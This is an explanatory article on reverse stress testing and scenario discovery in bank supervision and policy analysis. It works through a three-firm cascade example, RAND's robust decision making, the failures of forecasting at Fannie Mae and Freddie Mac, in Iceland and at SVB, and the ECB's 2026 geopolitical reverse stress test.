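# Reverse stress testing and scenario discovery as alternatives to loss forecasting

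## Predicting a loss and searching for a failure

Reverse stress testing and scenario discovery are methods for finding out what would make something fail, such as a bank, a regional water plan or a network of interdependent firms. Reverse stress testing developed in bank supervision, and scenario discovery in policy analysis. A loss forecast starts with an adverse event and estimates the resulting loss, either on average or in one stated bad case, whereas a reverse stress test starts with the damage and looks for events that would cause it. Scenario discovery takes a similar approach to policies. An analyst runs a model many times under different assumptions, then uses an algorithm to describe the runs in which the policy failed.

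Analysts mostly turn to these methods when they have a model they find useful but do not trust its predictions. Banks were in that position after the financial crisis of 2007–09, and water agencies are now because of climate change. People who model large numbers of interacting AI agents are in the same position, and they have hardly any past losses to check a forecast against.

### The terms and the two directions

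A *model* is a set of rules, usually a computer program, that turns assumptions into an outcome. A *scenario* is the set of conditions used in one run of the model. The *shock* is the part of the scenario that comes from outside, such as a recession, a cyberattack or the bankruptcy of a large customer. Bank supervisors usually use "scenario" to mean the events alone, whereas Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a book from the American research institute RAND, also include the decision-maker's chosen strategy.

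A *failure threshold* is the outcome that counts as failure, and someone has to state it before the search begins. It can be a number. In its *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the European Central Bank (ECB) gave 110 banks a threshold of a three-percentage-point fall in the ratio of their core capital to their risk-weighted assets. The threshold can also be an event, which may happen well before a firm runs out of money. Under the British rule in the PRA Rulebook's *Reverse stress testing* (2010), a firm's business plan has failed once the market loses confidence in the firm and it can no longer do business, for example because its trading partners want to end their contracts.

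Write $s$ for a scenario and $L = f(s)$ for the loss that the model computes from it. A forward stress test picks one severe scenario $s_0$ and computes $f(s_0)$, which is a loss forecast for that one case. A forecast of the average loss needs more, because it weights every scenario by its probability $p(s)$:

$$E[L] = \sum_s p(s)\, f(s)$$

A reverse stress test fixes a loss $L^*$ and looks for the scenarios that reach it:

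$$\{\, s : f(s) \ge L^* \,\}$$

The forward test yields one number, while the reverse test yields a set of scenarios, usually a large one, because very different events can do the same damage. Someone then has to choose which scenarios to worry about by their *plausibility*, which is how credible each one is, judged by a probability model, by history or by experts. The reverse test therefore still uses probability, but to rank scenarios rather than average over them, and a rough ranking is easier to defend than a full distribution. It also still depends on $f$, but an error in $f$ changes the set only if it moves some scenario across the threshold, while in a forward test any error at $s_0$ changes the estimated loss.

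### A cascade with three firms

The two directions can give quite different impressions of the same system, above all in a *cascade model*, where the failure of one unit can cause others connected to it to fail. Take three firms in a line:

A → B → C

Each arrow runs from a debtor to its creditor, which loses the full debt if the debtor fails. A owes B £5 million and B owes C £5 million. Each firm fails once its losses reach its buffer, which is £10 million for A, £4 million for B and £6 million for C.

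In one forward test, a shock costs A £10 million and A fails. B loses the £5 million that A owed it, which is more than its buffer, so B fails too. C then loses £5 million of its £6 million buffer and narrowly survives.

Now make the failure of C the threshold and search backwards. There are three routes:

- C loses £6 million directly.
- A loses £10 million and C separately loses £1 million.
- B loses £4 million and C separately loses £1 million.

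The last route needs a total shock of only £5 million, half the size of the one that C survived in the forward test. The forward test's result was correct for the shock it applied, but it missed this failure because it applied the shock to a different firm. Anyone can check three firms by hand, but a shock could hit about $10^{30}$ different groups among a hundred firms, so a search on that scale needs an algorithm.

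The diagram also leaves out how people react once trouble starts. C might hear about A's collapse and call in its loan to B early. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Principles for sound stress testing practices and supervision* (2009) describes similar reactions on a large scale during the financial crisis, when banks hoarded cash and refused to lend to each other, which dramatically amplified the initial shocks. It adds that extreme reactions are rare, carry little weight in models built on historical data, and are hard to model quantitatively.

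### What a model is good for when it cannot predict

So far everyone has known the debts. Suppose instead that nobody knows what B owes C, except that it is somewhere between £5 million and £8 million. The forward test no longer has a single answer: C survives the shock to A if the debt is below £6 million and fails otherwise. The reverse test holds up better. Anywhere in that range, the smallest shock that brings C down runs through B, at a total of £4–5 million against £6 million for a direct hit. A supervisor who cannot say whether C would survive can still say where to look first. (The range does matter. If B owed C less than £4 million, the direct hit would be the smallest.)

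This is a mild form of what policy analysts call *deep uncertainty*, in which people do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or the probabilities. Lempert and colleagues add disagreement over how to value the outcomes in the 2003 book. They respond with *exploratory modelling*, which means running the model hundreds to millions of times under different assumptions and treating none of the runs as a prediction. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, a RAND summary by Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), describes a model used this way as a map from assumptions to consequences. Such a map can be informative even if nobody knows which assumptions are true.

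Their terrorism insurance example shows how. After the September 11 attacks, the US Congress passed a law under which the government guaranteed insurers against losses from very large attacks. When renewal came up in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. Both assumed that without it, a future Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack. RAND's analysts could not predict what Congress would do either, so they let the share of uninsured losses that it would compensate range from 0 to 100 percent, varied 16 other parameters, and ran the model on thousands of combinations. That share and the likelihood of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses were the two parameters that best separated the runs in which renewal saved money from the rest. Had the two agencies assumed almost any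 level of compensation above zero, they would have concluded that renewal would save taxpayers money.

Congress could now see how much the official answer depended on one assumption that many people thought unrealistic, even though nobody had forecast the cost of terrorism any better than before. This account comes from RAND, which did the work, so its claim to have contributed significantly to the debate should be treated with some caution, but the logical point does not depend on that claim.

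Exploration can also miss failures. According to the 2003 book, a large enough collection of runs will "ideally" include one close to what actually happens. This is hard to achieve, because even a million runs of the three-firm model can't produce a failure caused by a fourth firm that the modeller left out.

### Where the two methods came from

Reverse stress testing in Britain predates the financial crisis that led regulators to require it. *Stress testing* (Brough, 2008), a set of slides from the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the UK's financial regulator, notes that a 2005 FSA discussion paper listed it as a third type of test, alongside replays of history and severe but unlikely events. The reverse test was meant to explore a firm's "point of failure".

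In December 2008, the FSA proposed making such tests a requirement. According to the trade-press report *FSA plans reverse stress tests*, it complained that firms were still choosing scenarios that were too mild and too short, and that most had not seriously challenged their own business models. It also suspected moral hazard, with managers believing they could handle moderate trouble themselves and expecting the authorities to step in if things got really bad. Langton (2009), in *FSA introduces reverse stress testing requirement*, reported the decision on 11 December 2009, which gave firms 12 months to comply. The rule took effect on 14 December 2010 and obliges a firm to "test its business plan to failure". *Reverse stress testing* (2023), from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which now supervises British banks, keeps that obligation in place.

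The Basel Committee issued its principles in May 2009, between the British proposal and the decision. Its review of the crisis found that banks' supposedly severe scenarios had typically produced losses of no more than a quarter's earnings. Risk managers who wanted something harsher had trouble getting it past senior management, who often regarded extreme scenarios as implausible. The ninth principle therefore asks banks to start from a known outcome, such as insolvency or a breach of capital rules, and ask what events could lead there. (The committee replaced the whole set in October 2018, as the Open Risk Manual's *BCBS D450* records.)

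Reversing the test should help with reluctant boards because it fixes the outcome at insolvency, whereas in a forward test the board can tone the scenario down before anyone computes a loss. The board can still dismiss the resulting scenario as far-fetched, but it is then arguing about a specific way the bank could fail.

RAND came to the idea from long-range planning. Steven Bankes described exploratory modelling in a 1993 article in *Operations Research*, and ten years later he, Robert Lempert and Steven Popper developed it into *robust decision making*, a procedure that tests policies over many possible futures and revises them where they fail. Their test case was sustainable development over the twenty-first century. Well-known failures of prediction, such as the failure to foresee the sudden and peaceful end of the Cold War, had discouraged people from analysing the long term, and Lempert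 and colleagues wanted a way to do it without a forecast. They looked for strategies that do reasonably well across a wide range of futures instead of the best strategy for one expected future. The 2013 summary describes this as running the analysis "backward", starting with a plan and then finding the futures in which it fails. Bank supervisors and RAND analysts both define the failure first, but supervisors mostly want to know which events would cause it, while analysts mostly want to know which assumptions would.

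### Three kinds of result

A *qualitative* result describes, without figures, how a failure would happen. The Basel Committee gives the example of a bank with large holdings of complex structured credit, the bundled loans at the centre of the crisis. If the bank had asked what could cause widespread losses on them, it might have noticed that its hedges would have to work in a market where few people were trading and the firms on the other side of the hedges were themselves in trouble. A bank can act on that finding without estimating any probabilities.

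A *quantitative* result is meant to measure something. For example, the FSA required banks that used their own credit-risk models to test whether they could meet their capital requirements in a recession of the kind that comes once in 25 years. The result is an amount of capital, which is useful only if it is about right. A reverse test can be just as quantitative. *Reverse Stress Testing Geopolitical Risk in Corporate Credit Portfolios* (Hurlin, Lajaunie and Pull, 2026) defines its test as a search for the most probable scenario that pushes a bank below a set capital ratio. Finding that scenario requires a probability distribution over scenarios, and errors in that distribution carry over to the result.

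Between these is the *semi-quantitative* result: a threshold, ranking or range that guides a decision without claiming to predict the size of a loss. RAND's work for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in Southern California, produced one. Analysts ran the agency's 2005 plan through 200 combinations of assumptions about climate, costs and the agency's ability to carry the plan out. The agency counted a run as a failure if the total cost came out at least 20 percent above the original best estimate, and nearly 120 runs did. High costs arose when three things happened together:

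- precipitation fell by 10 percent or more;
- the amount of it seeping into the region's aquifers fell by 3 percent or more;
- climate change hit imported water harder than expected.

The runs were spread over the range of assumptions, and nobody had said how likely each assumption was, so failure in 120 of 200 runs does not mean a 60 percent chance of failure. The three conditions are the useful result because the agency can watch for them.

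### The order of the work

Both traditions use the same five steps, under various names, and the three firms can illustrate them. The first step is to pose a question that somebody needs answered, such as whether C should go on lending to B. The second is to define failure, which here means that C's losses reach £6 million. The third is the search, which finds the route through B and C together.

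The fourth step is to check whether one event could plausibly hit B and C at once, and whether the route still holds if the assumed debts or the model itself change. The British rule requires firms to do part of this step by assessing how likely the adverse circumstances are.

The last step is to act on what the search found. If C cuts its loan to B from £5 million to £4 million, the smallest shock that can bring C down rises from £5 million to £6 million. In robust decision making, analysts then run the search again on the revised plan, because fixing one weakness can leave another as the easiest way to fail. A £6 million shock can now bring C down either through B or by hitting C directly, and lending B even less would not make C any safer against a direct hit.

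## Deciding whether a loss forecast can be trusted

Before replacing a loss forecast with a search for possible failures, it makes sense to check how reliable the forecast is. A bank can use a reliable forecast to decide how much capital to hold (the owners' money, which absorbs losses first), but it can't do that with a list of ways to fail. For frequent, small losses, such as defaults on ordinary car loans, lenders often have enough records to forecast well. Stress tests deal with rare and severe losses, for which the records are much poorer.

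### What a usable forecast needs

Most models of loan losses come down to one sum. In scenario $s$, the loss is

$$f(s) = \sum_i d_i(s)\, g_i(s)\, E_i$$

where $E_i$ is the amount at stake on loan $i$, $d_i(s)$ is the chance that the borrower defaults, and $g_i(s)$ is the share of the amount that the lender then loses. On £1 billion of mortgages, a 2 percent default rate and a 40 percent loss on each default come to £8 million. If a recession doubles the default rate and raises the loss per default to 60 percent, the total is £24 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so a forecaster who is moderately wrong about both can be badly wrong about the total.

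The chance of default has to come from observed frequencies, and so does the probability of the scenario if the forecast is of an average loss. Even a long record without a disaster leaves that probability uncertain. Suppose a firm has gone 30 years without a certain kind of disaster. If the yearly chance were $p$ and the years were independent, the chance of such a record would be $(1-p)^{30}$, which is 5 percent when $p$ is 9.5 percent. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, the firm can't rule out a yearly chance of nearly one in ten. If the disaster would cost £100 million, its average yearly cost could be anything from almost nothing to £9.5 million.

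A loss forecast has to take the amounts at stake from measured exposures. In the three-firm example, nobody could tell whether C would survive A's failure without knowing how much B owed C. Exposures also change during the forecast period, for example when a lender makes new loans.

The default rate and the loss share both depend on how people behave, so the forecast is reliable only if *behaviour stays stable under stress*. A default rate estimated in good years describes borrowers who can refinance or sell if they get into trouble. When house prices fall and lenders pull back, the same borrowers may be unable to do either.

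Finally, the model needs *a test on outcomes it was not fitted to*, because a good fit to old data may just reflect accidents in that data. Such a test is hard to arrange for severe scenarios because they seldom happen, and a forecaster can always excuse a wrong forecast by saying it applied only to the scenario. An analyst can partly get around this after a bad event by putting the actual conditions into the old model and comparing the computed losses with the real ones. Any remaining error then comes from the model, not the choice of scenario.

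| What the forecast needs | Question for the forecaster | Effect if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Observed frequencies | How often has this kind of loss happened in the data? | The probability is a guess, and the average loss is off by the same factor |
| Measured exposures | Who could lose how much, now and later in the period? | The total leaves out losses on whatever nobody counted |
| Stable behaviour | Do people act in a crisis as they did in the data? | The error grows with the shock, and the forecast is usually too low |
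| A test on fresh outcomes | How far off was the model on data the modeller had not used? | Nobody knows how big the error is |

A large mortgage lender should do well on the first two. A market in new financial products or a population of AI agents will have trouble with all four.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

A clear failure of loss forecasting comes from the US mortgage market, which had plenty of data. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-sponsored companies that buy or guarantee home mortgages. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of them. A 1992 law created the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO) to supervise the two companies and required it to set their minimum capital using a stress test. Each company had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad credit and interest-rate conditions, plus 30 percent for management and operational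 risk. OFHEO took almost a decade to build the test. When it took effect in 2002, prominent economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company meeting the standard was "effectively zero".

Both companies held far more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they later received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

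Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, worked out what had gone wrong by rebuilding OFHEO's published model of defaults for 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about 75 percent of the companies' business. The model gave each loan a chance of default based on factors such as its age, its size relative to the value of the house, and the likelihood that the house was now worth less than the debt. They then ran the model with the actual path of house prices and interest rates, as if OFHEO had foreseen both perfectly. The actual two-year default rate was about 2 percent at the end of 2007 and 2.5 percent in 2008, but the model predicted around 0.5 percent in both years.

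OFHEO estimated the model on mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. When Frame and colleagues re-estimated it every quarter, using the most recent seven years of data, the forecast errors during the housing bust fell by about half. Default had come to depend much more on how much of the house's value the loan covered. In the older data, borrowers whose loans covered more than 90 percent were about four times as likely to default as those whose loans covered less than 60 percent. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely.

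The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO took its house prices from the region around Texas in the 1980s and early 1990s, so they fell by 11 percent from their peak, while actual prices fell by almost 18 percent. Prices in the scenario also rose slightly for the first ten quarters, when new mortgages are most at risk of default. Frame and colleagues criticise this early rise but don't treat the mild fall as a flaw in itself, since a scenario harsh enough to rule out any failure could cost more than it was worth.

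Even with an updated model and the real fall in prices, the test would still have covered only loans already on the books, and more than half of the mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 or 2007. According to the improved version of the test, the companies could have survived with no capital at all if the same housing bust had come two years earlier, which Frame and colleagues don't find plausible. OFHEO left out new loans because including them would have meant guessing how many the companies would buy and how risky they would be. The General Accounting Office, which audits US government agencies, advised against such guesses in 2002.

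OFHEO therefore had good frequencies and well-measured current exposures, but its default estimates were still wrong by a factor of four or five. The findings of Frame and colleagues call for some caution because they had to use a commercial dataset instead of the companies' own data. They also knew the outcome when they chose their improvements, although re-estimating a model on recent data doesn't require hindsight.

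### Tests of whole banking systems before 2008

Stress tests misled the International Monetary Fund as well as OFHEO. In an assessment of Iceland published on 19 August 2008, the Fund wrote that "stress tests suggest that the system is resilient". The country's largest banks collapsed within two months. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012) quote that assessment in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, their review of *macro* stress tests, which cover a whole banking system. They knew of no such test that had detected the growing danger before the crisis.

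Their main explanation is that the models reversed the order of events in a crisis. In a typical test, a huge recession harms the banks, but across 43 banking crises in 30 countries, output on average shrank significantly only after the crisis had begun. A financial system is fragile when a shock of ordinary size can bring it down because banks' reactions reinforce each other, as the Basel Committee had also observed. The models mostly left those reactions out, so only enormous shocks produced any damage in them. Forecasters also generally gave a single figure with no error band.

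The inputs were also misleading because profits are high, defaults are low and markets are calm just before a crisis, so banks start the test looking unusually strong. Alfaro and Drehmann's *Macro stress tests and crises* (2009) compares simple stress tests with a large sample of past banking crises. Unless the economy was already weak, the vast majority of scenarios based on historical data were not severe enough.

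New products made matters worse because they had no history. Before the crisis, analysts commonly assumed that bonds backed by pools of loans would behave like company bonds with the same credit rating. Borio and colleagues tested this assumption with an extreme scenario. They gave each rating the highest default rate ever recorded for company bonds, essentially that of the Great Depression, and cut the price of the surviving bonds by three times their worst annual loss since 1990. Actual losses on the loan-backed bonds were still larger than in this scenario for every rating except the highest.

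### Interest rates and Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, is a less clear example of a failure of stress testing, though it is often cited as one. Its losses came partly from rising interest rates, which reduce the value of bonds bought when rates were lower. The US Federal Reserve had hardly tested for rising rates. According to CU Times (2023), almost all its scenarios since 2013 had been recessions with falling inflation and falling short-term rates. The exceptions were those of 2013 and 2015.

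The Fed tested banks against falling interest rates because of how it designed its severe scenario. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2023), it modelled the scenario on post-war American recessions, set the path of unemployment first and derived the other variables from it. In the 2022 version, the yield on ten-year government bonds fell to 0.7 percent by the third quarter, according to figures in a Mises Wire commentary. The Fed instead raised its policy rate by five percentage points between early 2022 and May 2023. Testing falling rates was still reasonable. The European Banking Authority's *2025 EU-Wide Stress Test* (2025) reports that persistently low rates hurt banks' interest income more than sharp rises did in its last three exercises, but interest income was not the main concern at SVB.

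A better scenario would not have caught SVB, because the bank had never taken the Fed's test. Banks entered the programme when their average assets reached $100 billion, which SVB's did only at the end of 2021 (Fortune, 2023), and a phase-in period of two to three years followed. Fed supervisors found the problem without a forecast. In November 2021, they raised serious concerns about how the bank was managing its interest-rate risk and its ready cash, according to Kitco's *Fed's Barr says first learned of risks at SVB* (2023). In its own review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's management first, and then the Fed's supervisors for not acting forcefully enough. Feldberg (2024) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that stress tests "aren't the right tool for every risk", which seems true of this case.

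### When somebody needs a number

Critics concede that loss forecasts have sometimes been very useful. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, the US government announced a stress test of its 19 largest banking groups, each with more than $100 billion in assets. The results showed which groups were short of capital. Many people found the exercise credible, and it reduced uncertainty about the banks.

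Borio and colleagues think that a crisis makes such a test easier because everyone can see where the losses are coming from, the economy is already weak, and bankers can no longer dismiss bad scenarios. The Treasury was also ready to supply any missing capital that a bank couldn't raise from investors, which Frame and colleagues consider critical to the test's success. The episode is therefore good evidence that a loss forecast can help stabilise a banking system, but weaker evidence that the forecast was accurate.

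The more general argument for forecasts is that some decisions require a loss estimate. A bank has to record an amount in its accounts for the loans it expects to go bad. An insurer has to charge at least the average loss plus its costs. If it knows only that three conditions together lead to disaster, it can exclude them from the policy, but it can't set a premium for covering them. Regulators also need an amount to set capital requirements, and the Fed bases its requirements partly on its projected losses.

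A capital requirement doesn't have to come from a forecast, though. The 1992 law that required the stress test also set a minimum for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac of 2.5 percent of the assets on their balance sheets plus 0.45 percent of the mortgages they guaranteed. Between 2003 and 2007, this crude minimum ranged from 3 to 4.5 percent for Freddie Mac, while its requirement under the stress test stayed below 2 percent despite ten years of careful modelling. The fixed minimum wasn't enough either. A fixed percentage also gives a company no reason to prefer safe loans to risky ones, which is the best argument for trying to forecast losses despite the record of past forecasts.

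### How good the forecasts are now

The EBA's 2025 stress test includes a rare check of old forecasts against actual losses. It covers operational risk, which includes misconduct fines and payment system failures, and uses the losses that banks had projected for 2023 and 2024 under the baseline scenario, meaning the expected course of the economy. Banks were generally accurate for the first year. For the second, they tended to underestimate misconduct losses, which come in large, irregular cases with little in common. In the 2025 test, banks projected €20.3 billion of losses from major misconduct cases over three years of severe crisis, slightly less than they had lost on such cases in the previous three years, when there was no severe crisis.

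The severe scenario can't be checked this way, because it didn't happen. In that scenario, 64 banks would lose €547 billion over three years and their core capital ratio would fall by 3.7 percentage points. In the 2023 test, the ratio fell by 4.79 points under a scenario of broadly similar severity. The EBA attributes the smaller fall mostly to banks' stronger starting position and higher income, which it expects to decline.

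Something similar happened in the United States. The Federal Reserve projected a fall in the banks' capital ratio of between 2.1 and 2.8 percentage points every year from 2020 to 2024, but of 1.8 points in 2025. The Federal Reserve (2025) attributes part of the change to revenue models that are sensitive to recent data, and part to unusual trading positions that some banks held in early October 2024, when it measured them. Higher profits do help a bank absorb losses, but a forecast that improves because recent years were good has the same weakness that Borio and colleagues found in the tests before 2008.

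Unlike OFHEO, the Fed revises its models. Its *Supervisory Stress Test Model Documentation* (2025) lists the changes proposed for 2026 and gives a reason for each. Banks have long wanted more openness. Goldman Sachs, which has an interest in lower capital requirements, complains of opaque models and volatile results. But openness may discourage revision. OFHEO had to publish every parameter of its model in the government's official journal, and Frame and colleagues suspect that this is one reason it never changed them.

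### Predicting, ranking and locating a threshold

A model that forecasts losses badly may still be useful for other purposes. Suppose a model always computes a quarter of the true loss. Its forecasts are far too low, but it ranks options perfectly, since the option with the smallest computed loss also has the smallest true loss. Using it to locate a failure threshold is dangerous, because the computed loss reaches the threshold only when the true loss is four times the threshold.

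OFHEO's default model was wrong by about as much, and its record is also mixed. It correctly identified mortgages with small down payments as the ones to avoid, both before and during the crisis. But anyone using it to decide how much extra to charge for them would have relied on a ratio of four when the true ratio was heading for 16.

Frame and colleagues also calculated when the estimated ten-year loss on the 30-year mortgages would have passed the fixed minimum of 45 basis points (0.45 percent) under OFHEO's own scenario.

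| Default model | Estimated loss passes 45 basis points | Estimated loss at the takeover, September 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original | Third quarter of 2008 | 51 basis points |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 170 basis points |
| Re-estimated, with credit scores, local unemployment and other additions | Near the end of 2007 | About 370 basis points |

The original model would have triggered a warning in the quarter when the companies failed. The two better models' loss estimates differ by more than a factor of two but cross the threshold at almost the same time, so a supervisor could have acted then without knowing which estimate to believe.

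Ranking options by forecast loss is unreliable when the forecast errors differ between options. The EBA found that banks that make more use of statistical models for their corporate loans tend to project higher losses in the most vulnerable industries. Ranking banks by projected loss might therefore put some near the top because they modelled their risks more carefully.

Thresholds are hardest to locate when failures spread. The *branching ratio* $R$ is the average number of further failures that one failure directly causes. If $R$ is below one and stays constant, a single failure leads on average to a total of

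$$1 + R + R^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-R}$$

failures. If the best available estimate puts $R$ between 0.8 and 0.95, the total is anywhere from 5 to 20, which is a poor forecast. It is still clear that the cascade will tend to die out, and that a measure which lowers $R$ helps. But if the estimate runs from 0.9 to 1.1, nobody can say whether the cascade will die out or keep growing, so the threshold is as uncertain as the loss.

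The threshold can also be set on the wrong variable. SVB's main capital ratio was 14.9 percent, against a regulatory minimum of 6 percent, according to the Mises Wire figures. A search for scenarios that would push the ratio below 6 percent could easily have missed the danger from SVB's heavy reliance on uninsured deposits, which customers had good reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble.

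A model without feedback will overestimate the shock needed to break the banking system, for the same reason that it underestimates losses. Borio and colleagues use this to test the model. If only an absurdly large shock can break the banking system in the model, it is more likely that the model is missing something than that the system is so resilient.

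## How bank supervisors run a reverse stress test

In December 2025, the European Central Bank announced that it would ask 110 of the euro area's biggest banks what kind of political shock would cost them a fixed amount of capital, according to Reuters' *ECB to quiz 110 banks on geopolitical risk impact* (2025). The banks already had to run a reverse stress test in 2026 as part of their own assessments of how much capital they need. The ECB replaced that test with its own and set the same minimum capital loss for every bank, which made the answers easier to compare.

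In this exercise the supervisor set the failure threshold, and the banks searched for scenarios that would reach it. Supervisors of clearing houses, the firms that guarantee trades in financial markets, do much more of the searching themselves.

### Choosing the threshold

The target was a fall of at least three percentage points in a bank's Common Equity Tier 1 (CET1) ratio, which is its core capital divided by its risk-weighted assets. Core capital is mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. Risk-weighted assets are the bank's assets weighted by risk, so a safe government bond may count as zero and an ordinary company loan at its full value.

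$$\text{CET1 ratio} = \frac{\text{core capital}}{\text{risk-weighted assets}}$$

A bank with €15 billion of core capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 15 percent, and the target is a fall to 12 percent. If its risk-weighted assets stay the same, it has to lose €3 billion to get there. But borrowers become riskier in a recession, which tends to increase risk-weighted assets. If those assets rise to €110 billion, a 12 percent ratio means €13.2 billion of capital, so a loss of €1.8 billion is enough.

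The ECB based the 300-basis-point figure on the past 15 to 20 years, which include the global financial crisis and the euro area's sovereign debt crisis. Among EU banking sectors that lost capital in a given year, the median fall was about 225 to 250 basis points, so the ECB considers 300 conservative but not excessively severe. About a fifth of the banks chose a higher target.

For a single bank, a fall of 300 basis points is less extreme than this comparison suggests. The comparison uses the median historical fall, so half of the falls were larger, and each figure covers a whole banking sector, in which some banks will have fallen further. A bank that drops from 15 to 12 percent in a year has had a very bad year, but it is normally still in business. The British rule requires a much worse scenario, because a firm has to test its business plan to the point of failure.

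The ECB could instead have set a level to which every bank's ratio had to fall, such as 10 percent. This would have been closer to real failure, but a bank starting at 20 percent would have needed a fall of ten points, while one starting at 13 percent would have needed only three. The strongest banks would have had to devise extreme scenarios far outside the data behind their models. A fixed fall avoids this problem, but it doesn't show at what point any particular bank would fail.

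The ECB warns against comparing its target with the results of the EU-wide stress tests, such as the fall of 3.7 percentage points in 2025. Those tests hold each bank's balance sheet constant and put caps and floors on some of the bank's projections. In the reverse test, banks used their own models and could assume their lending would grow or shrink.

### From a political event to a loss

Each bank then had to write a scenario that would reach the target. The ECB asked for the scenario most relevant to the bank's own business, which need not be the most likely one. A bank could name up to five events as triggers. It also had to explain how they would reach its accounts through three *transmission channels*:

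- financial markets, where investors become nervous and prices fall;
- the real economy, for example through disrupted trade or expensive energy;
- safety and security, which covers physical damage, conflict and cyberattacks.

Suppose the example bank has lent €40 billion to manufacturers and picks as its scenario a war that cuts off much of their energy supply. If 10 percent of these loans default and the bank loses 45 percent of the amount on each, it loses €1.8 billion. Lower interest income might cost another €0.5 billion and trading losses €0.2 billion. The total of €2.5 billion is below the €3 billion target, so the bank must make the war longer or the energy shortage worse and rerun its models. Running a reverse test by trial and error in this way yields one of the many scenarios that could cause the same loss.

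The ECB did not let banks assume any government support beyond what governments had already approved, because it thinks a prudent bank shouldn't count on being rescued. The ban matters more in a reverse test than in a forward one. A bank that assumes the state will help its borrowers through a crisis will need a bigger crisis to lose three points of capital, so it will look safer than it is. Banks could still assume that central banks would change interest rates.

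### The scenarios that came back

The banks' scenarios varied widely. Military conflict, disrupted supply chains, sanctions, political instability and cyberattacks were among the most common triggers. About a quarter of the banks named a conflict in the Middle East, including the closure of the Strait of Hormuz. Others described an escalation of the war in Ukraine, trade disruption between China and the United States, or tensions in the Taiwan Strait. The ECB regards this variety as evidence that the exercise was useful. A forward test with one common scenario would have covered only one of these possibilities.

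The ways banks lost money varied less. The ECB sorted the scenarios by whether they combined a recession with high inflation and by whether interest rates rose or fell. In most of them, banks lost capital through bad loans or lower net interest income, the difference between what a bank earns on loans and what it pays for funding. Falling interest rates hurt this income in particular. Banks with large trading businesses also lost fees and trading profits. Bad loans were concentrated in industries that depend on trade, energy and supply chains, including farming, construction, manufacturing and transport.

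The ECB found that some banks did the work poorly. Some ran simulations with no clear connection to their most exposed loans, some were too optimistic about how much they could expand their lending in a crisis, and some showed loan losses falling when they should have risen.

### When a bank needs an implausibly large shock

The ECB also compared each bank's assumptions about output, inflation, unemployment and property prices with the historical record, and found that some banks needed much more extreme shocks than others to lose the same 300 basis points.

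There are two explanations for a bank that needs a shock beyond anything statistically plausible. Its business may really be low-risk, or its model may respond too weakly to bad news. A simple calculation shows why the answer alone can't settle it. If a bank's capital ratio falls by $b$ basis points for every percentage point that output falls, the shock it needs is

$$x^* = \frac{300}{b}$$

A bank with $b = 100$ needs a 3 percent fall in output, and one with $b = 50$ needs 6 percent. But a bank whose true $b$ is 100 will also report 6 percent if its model halves that figure. This would worry the ECB, because the bank's model would understate new risks as well as familiar ones.

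Borio and colleagues would lean towards blaming the model when only an absurd shock seems able to get a whole banking system into trouble. It is more credible that a single bank is actually safe, since some banks hold mostly safe assets. A supervisor can compare the bank with others that have similar loans, and can run the bank's model on a past crisis, as Frame and colleagues did with OFHEO's model. The ECB found that some banks' loan losses and interest income responded unusually strongly or weakly to the economy, so the models probably cause at least some of the differences between banks' results.

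### Losing capital without losing cash

A bank can fail by running out of cash while it still has capital, as SVB's history suggests. The *liquidity coverage ratio* compares a bank's cash and easily sold assets with the net amount it would expect to pay out over 30 days of stress. The minimum is 100 percent. The ECB asked banks how their scenarios would change this ratio over a year. In their answers, the median fell from 186 to 163 percent, and the range for the middle half of banks fell from 175–204 percent to 150–185 percent.

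This result is surprisingly mild for banks that have just lost three points of capital. Depositors and lenders have good reason to leave a bank that is losing money quickly. To pay them, the bank may have to sell assets at a loss, which uses up more capital and may frighten more of them. The ECB concluded that many banks' stress tests generally don't capture this link well, and several banks projected no meaningful strain on their liquidity. In foreign currency, a particular weak point, some banks fell below 100 percent, while others assumed that little or nothing would change.

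The banks may have been right despite these figures, because they started with plenty of liquidity. The choice of threshold probably also contributed to the figures. It concerned only capital, so a bank could reach it through loans that went bad slowly without alarming depositors. If the ECB had also asked for a scenario that took the liquidity ratio down to 100 percent, banks would have had to consider a run on their deposits.

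The capital target also excluded operational problems, such as computer failures, which banks reported separately. Each bank could list up to five relevant dangers. Of the 110 banks, 86 listed cyberattacks, 57 ranked them first, and 44 listed the loss of an outside supplier's services. Several banks did include an attack on a country's infrastructure in their main scenario, where they lost money because borrowers defaulted.

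### When many banks have the same plan

Finally, the ECB asked each bank how it would respond to its scenario. Of the banks, 59 percent said they would suspend or cut dividends, 50 percent would reduce or stop new business, 47 percent would tighten lending standards, 40 percent would sell loan portfolios or other assets, and 22 percent would raise new capital. Where banks estimated the effects, these actions would make up for a material share of the lost capital.

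Most of these plans look reasonable for one bank acting alone. Take the example bank after the shock, with €12 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets. It sells loans that count for €10 billion, both in its accounts and in its risk-weighted assets. If buyers pay 2 percent less than the loans' value in the accounts, the bank loses €0.2 billion, and its ratio becomes

$$\frac{12 - 0.2}{100 - 10} \approx 13.1\%$$

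The sale has reversed more than a third of the fall in the capital ratio. But if other banks are selling similar loans and the discount is 15 percent, the bank loses €1.5 billion and its ratio drops from 12 percent to about 11.7 percent, so the bank would have done better to keep the loans. Selling loans of this kind raises the ratio only if the discount is smaller than the ratio itself. The plan's success therefore depends on what other banks do, which no bank can find out from its own model.

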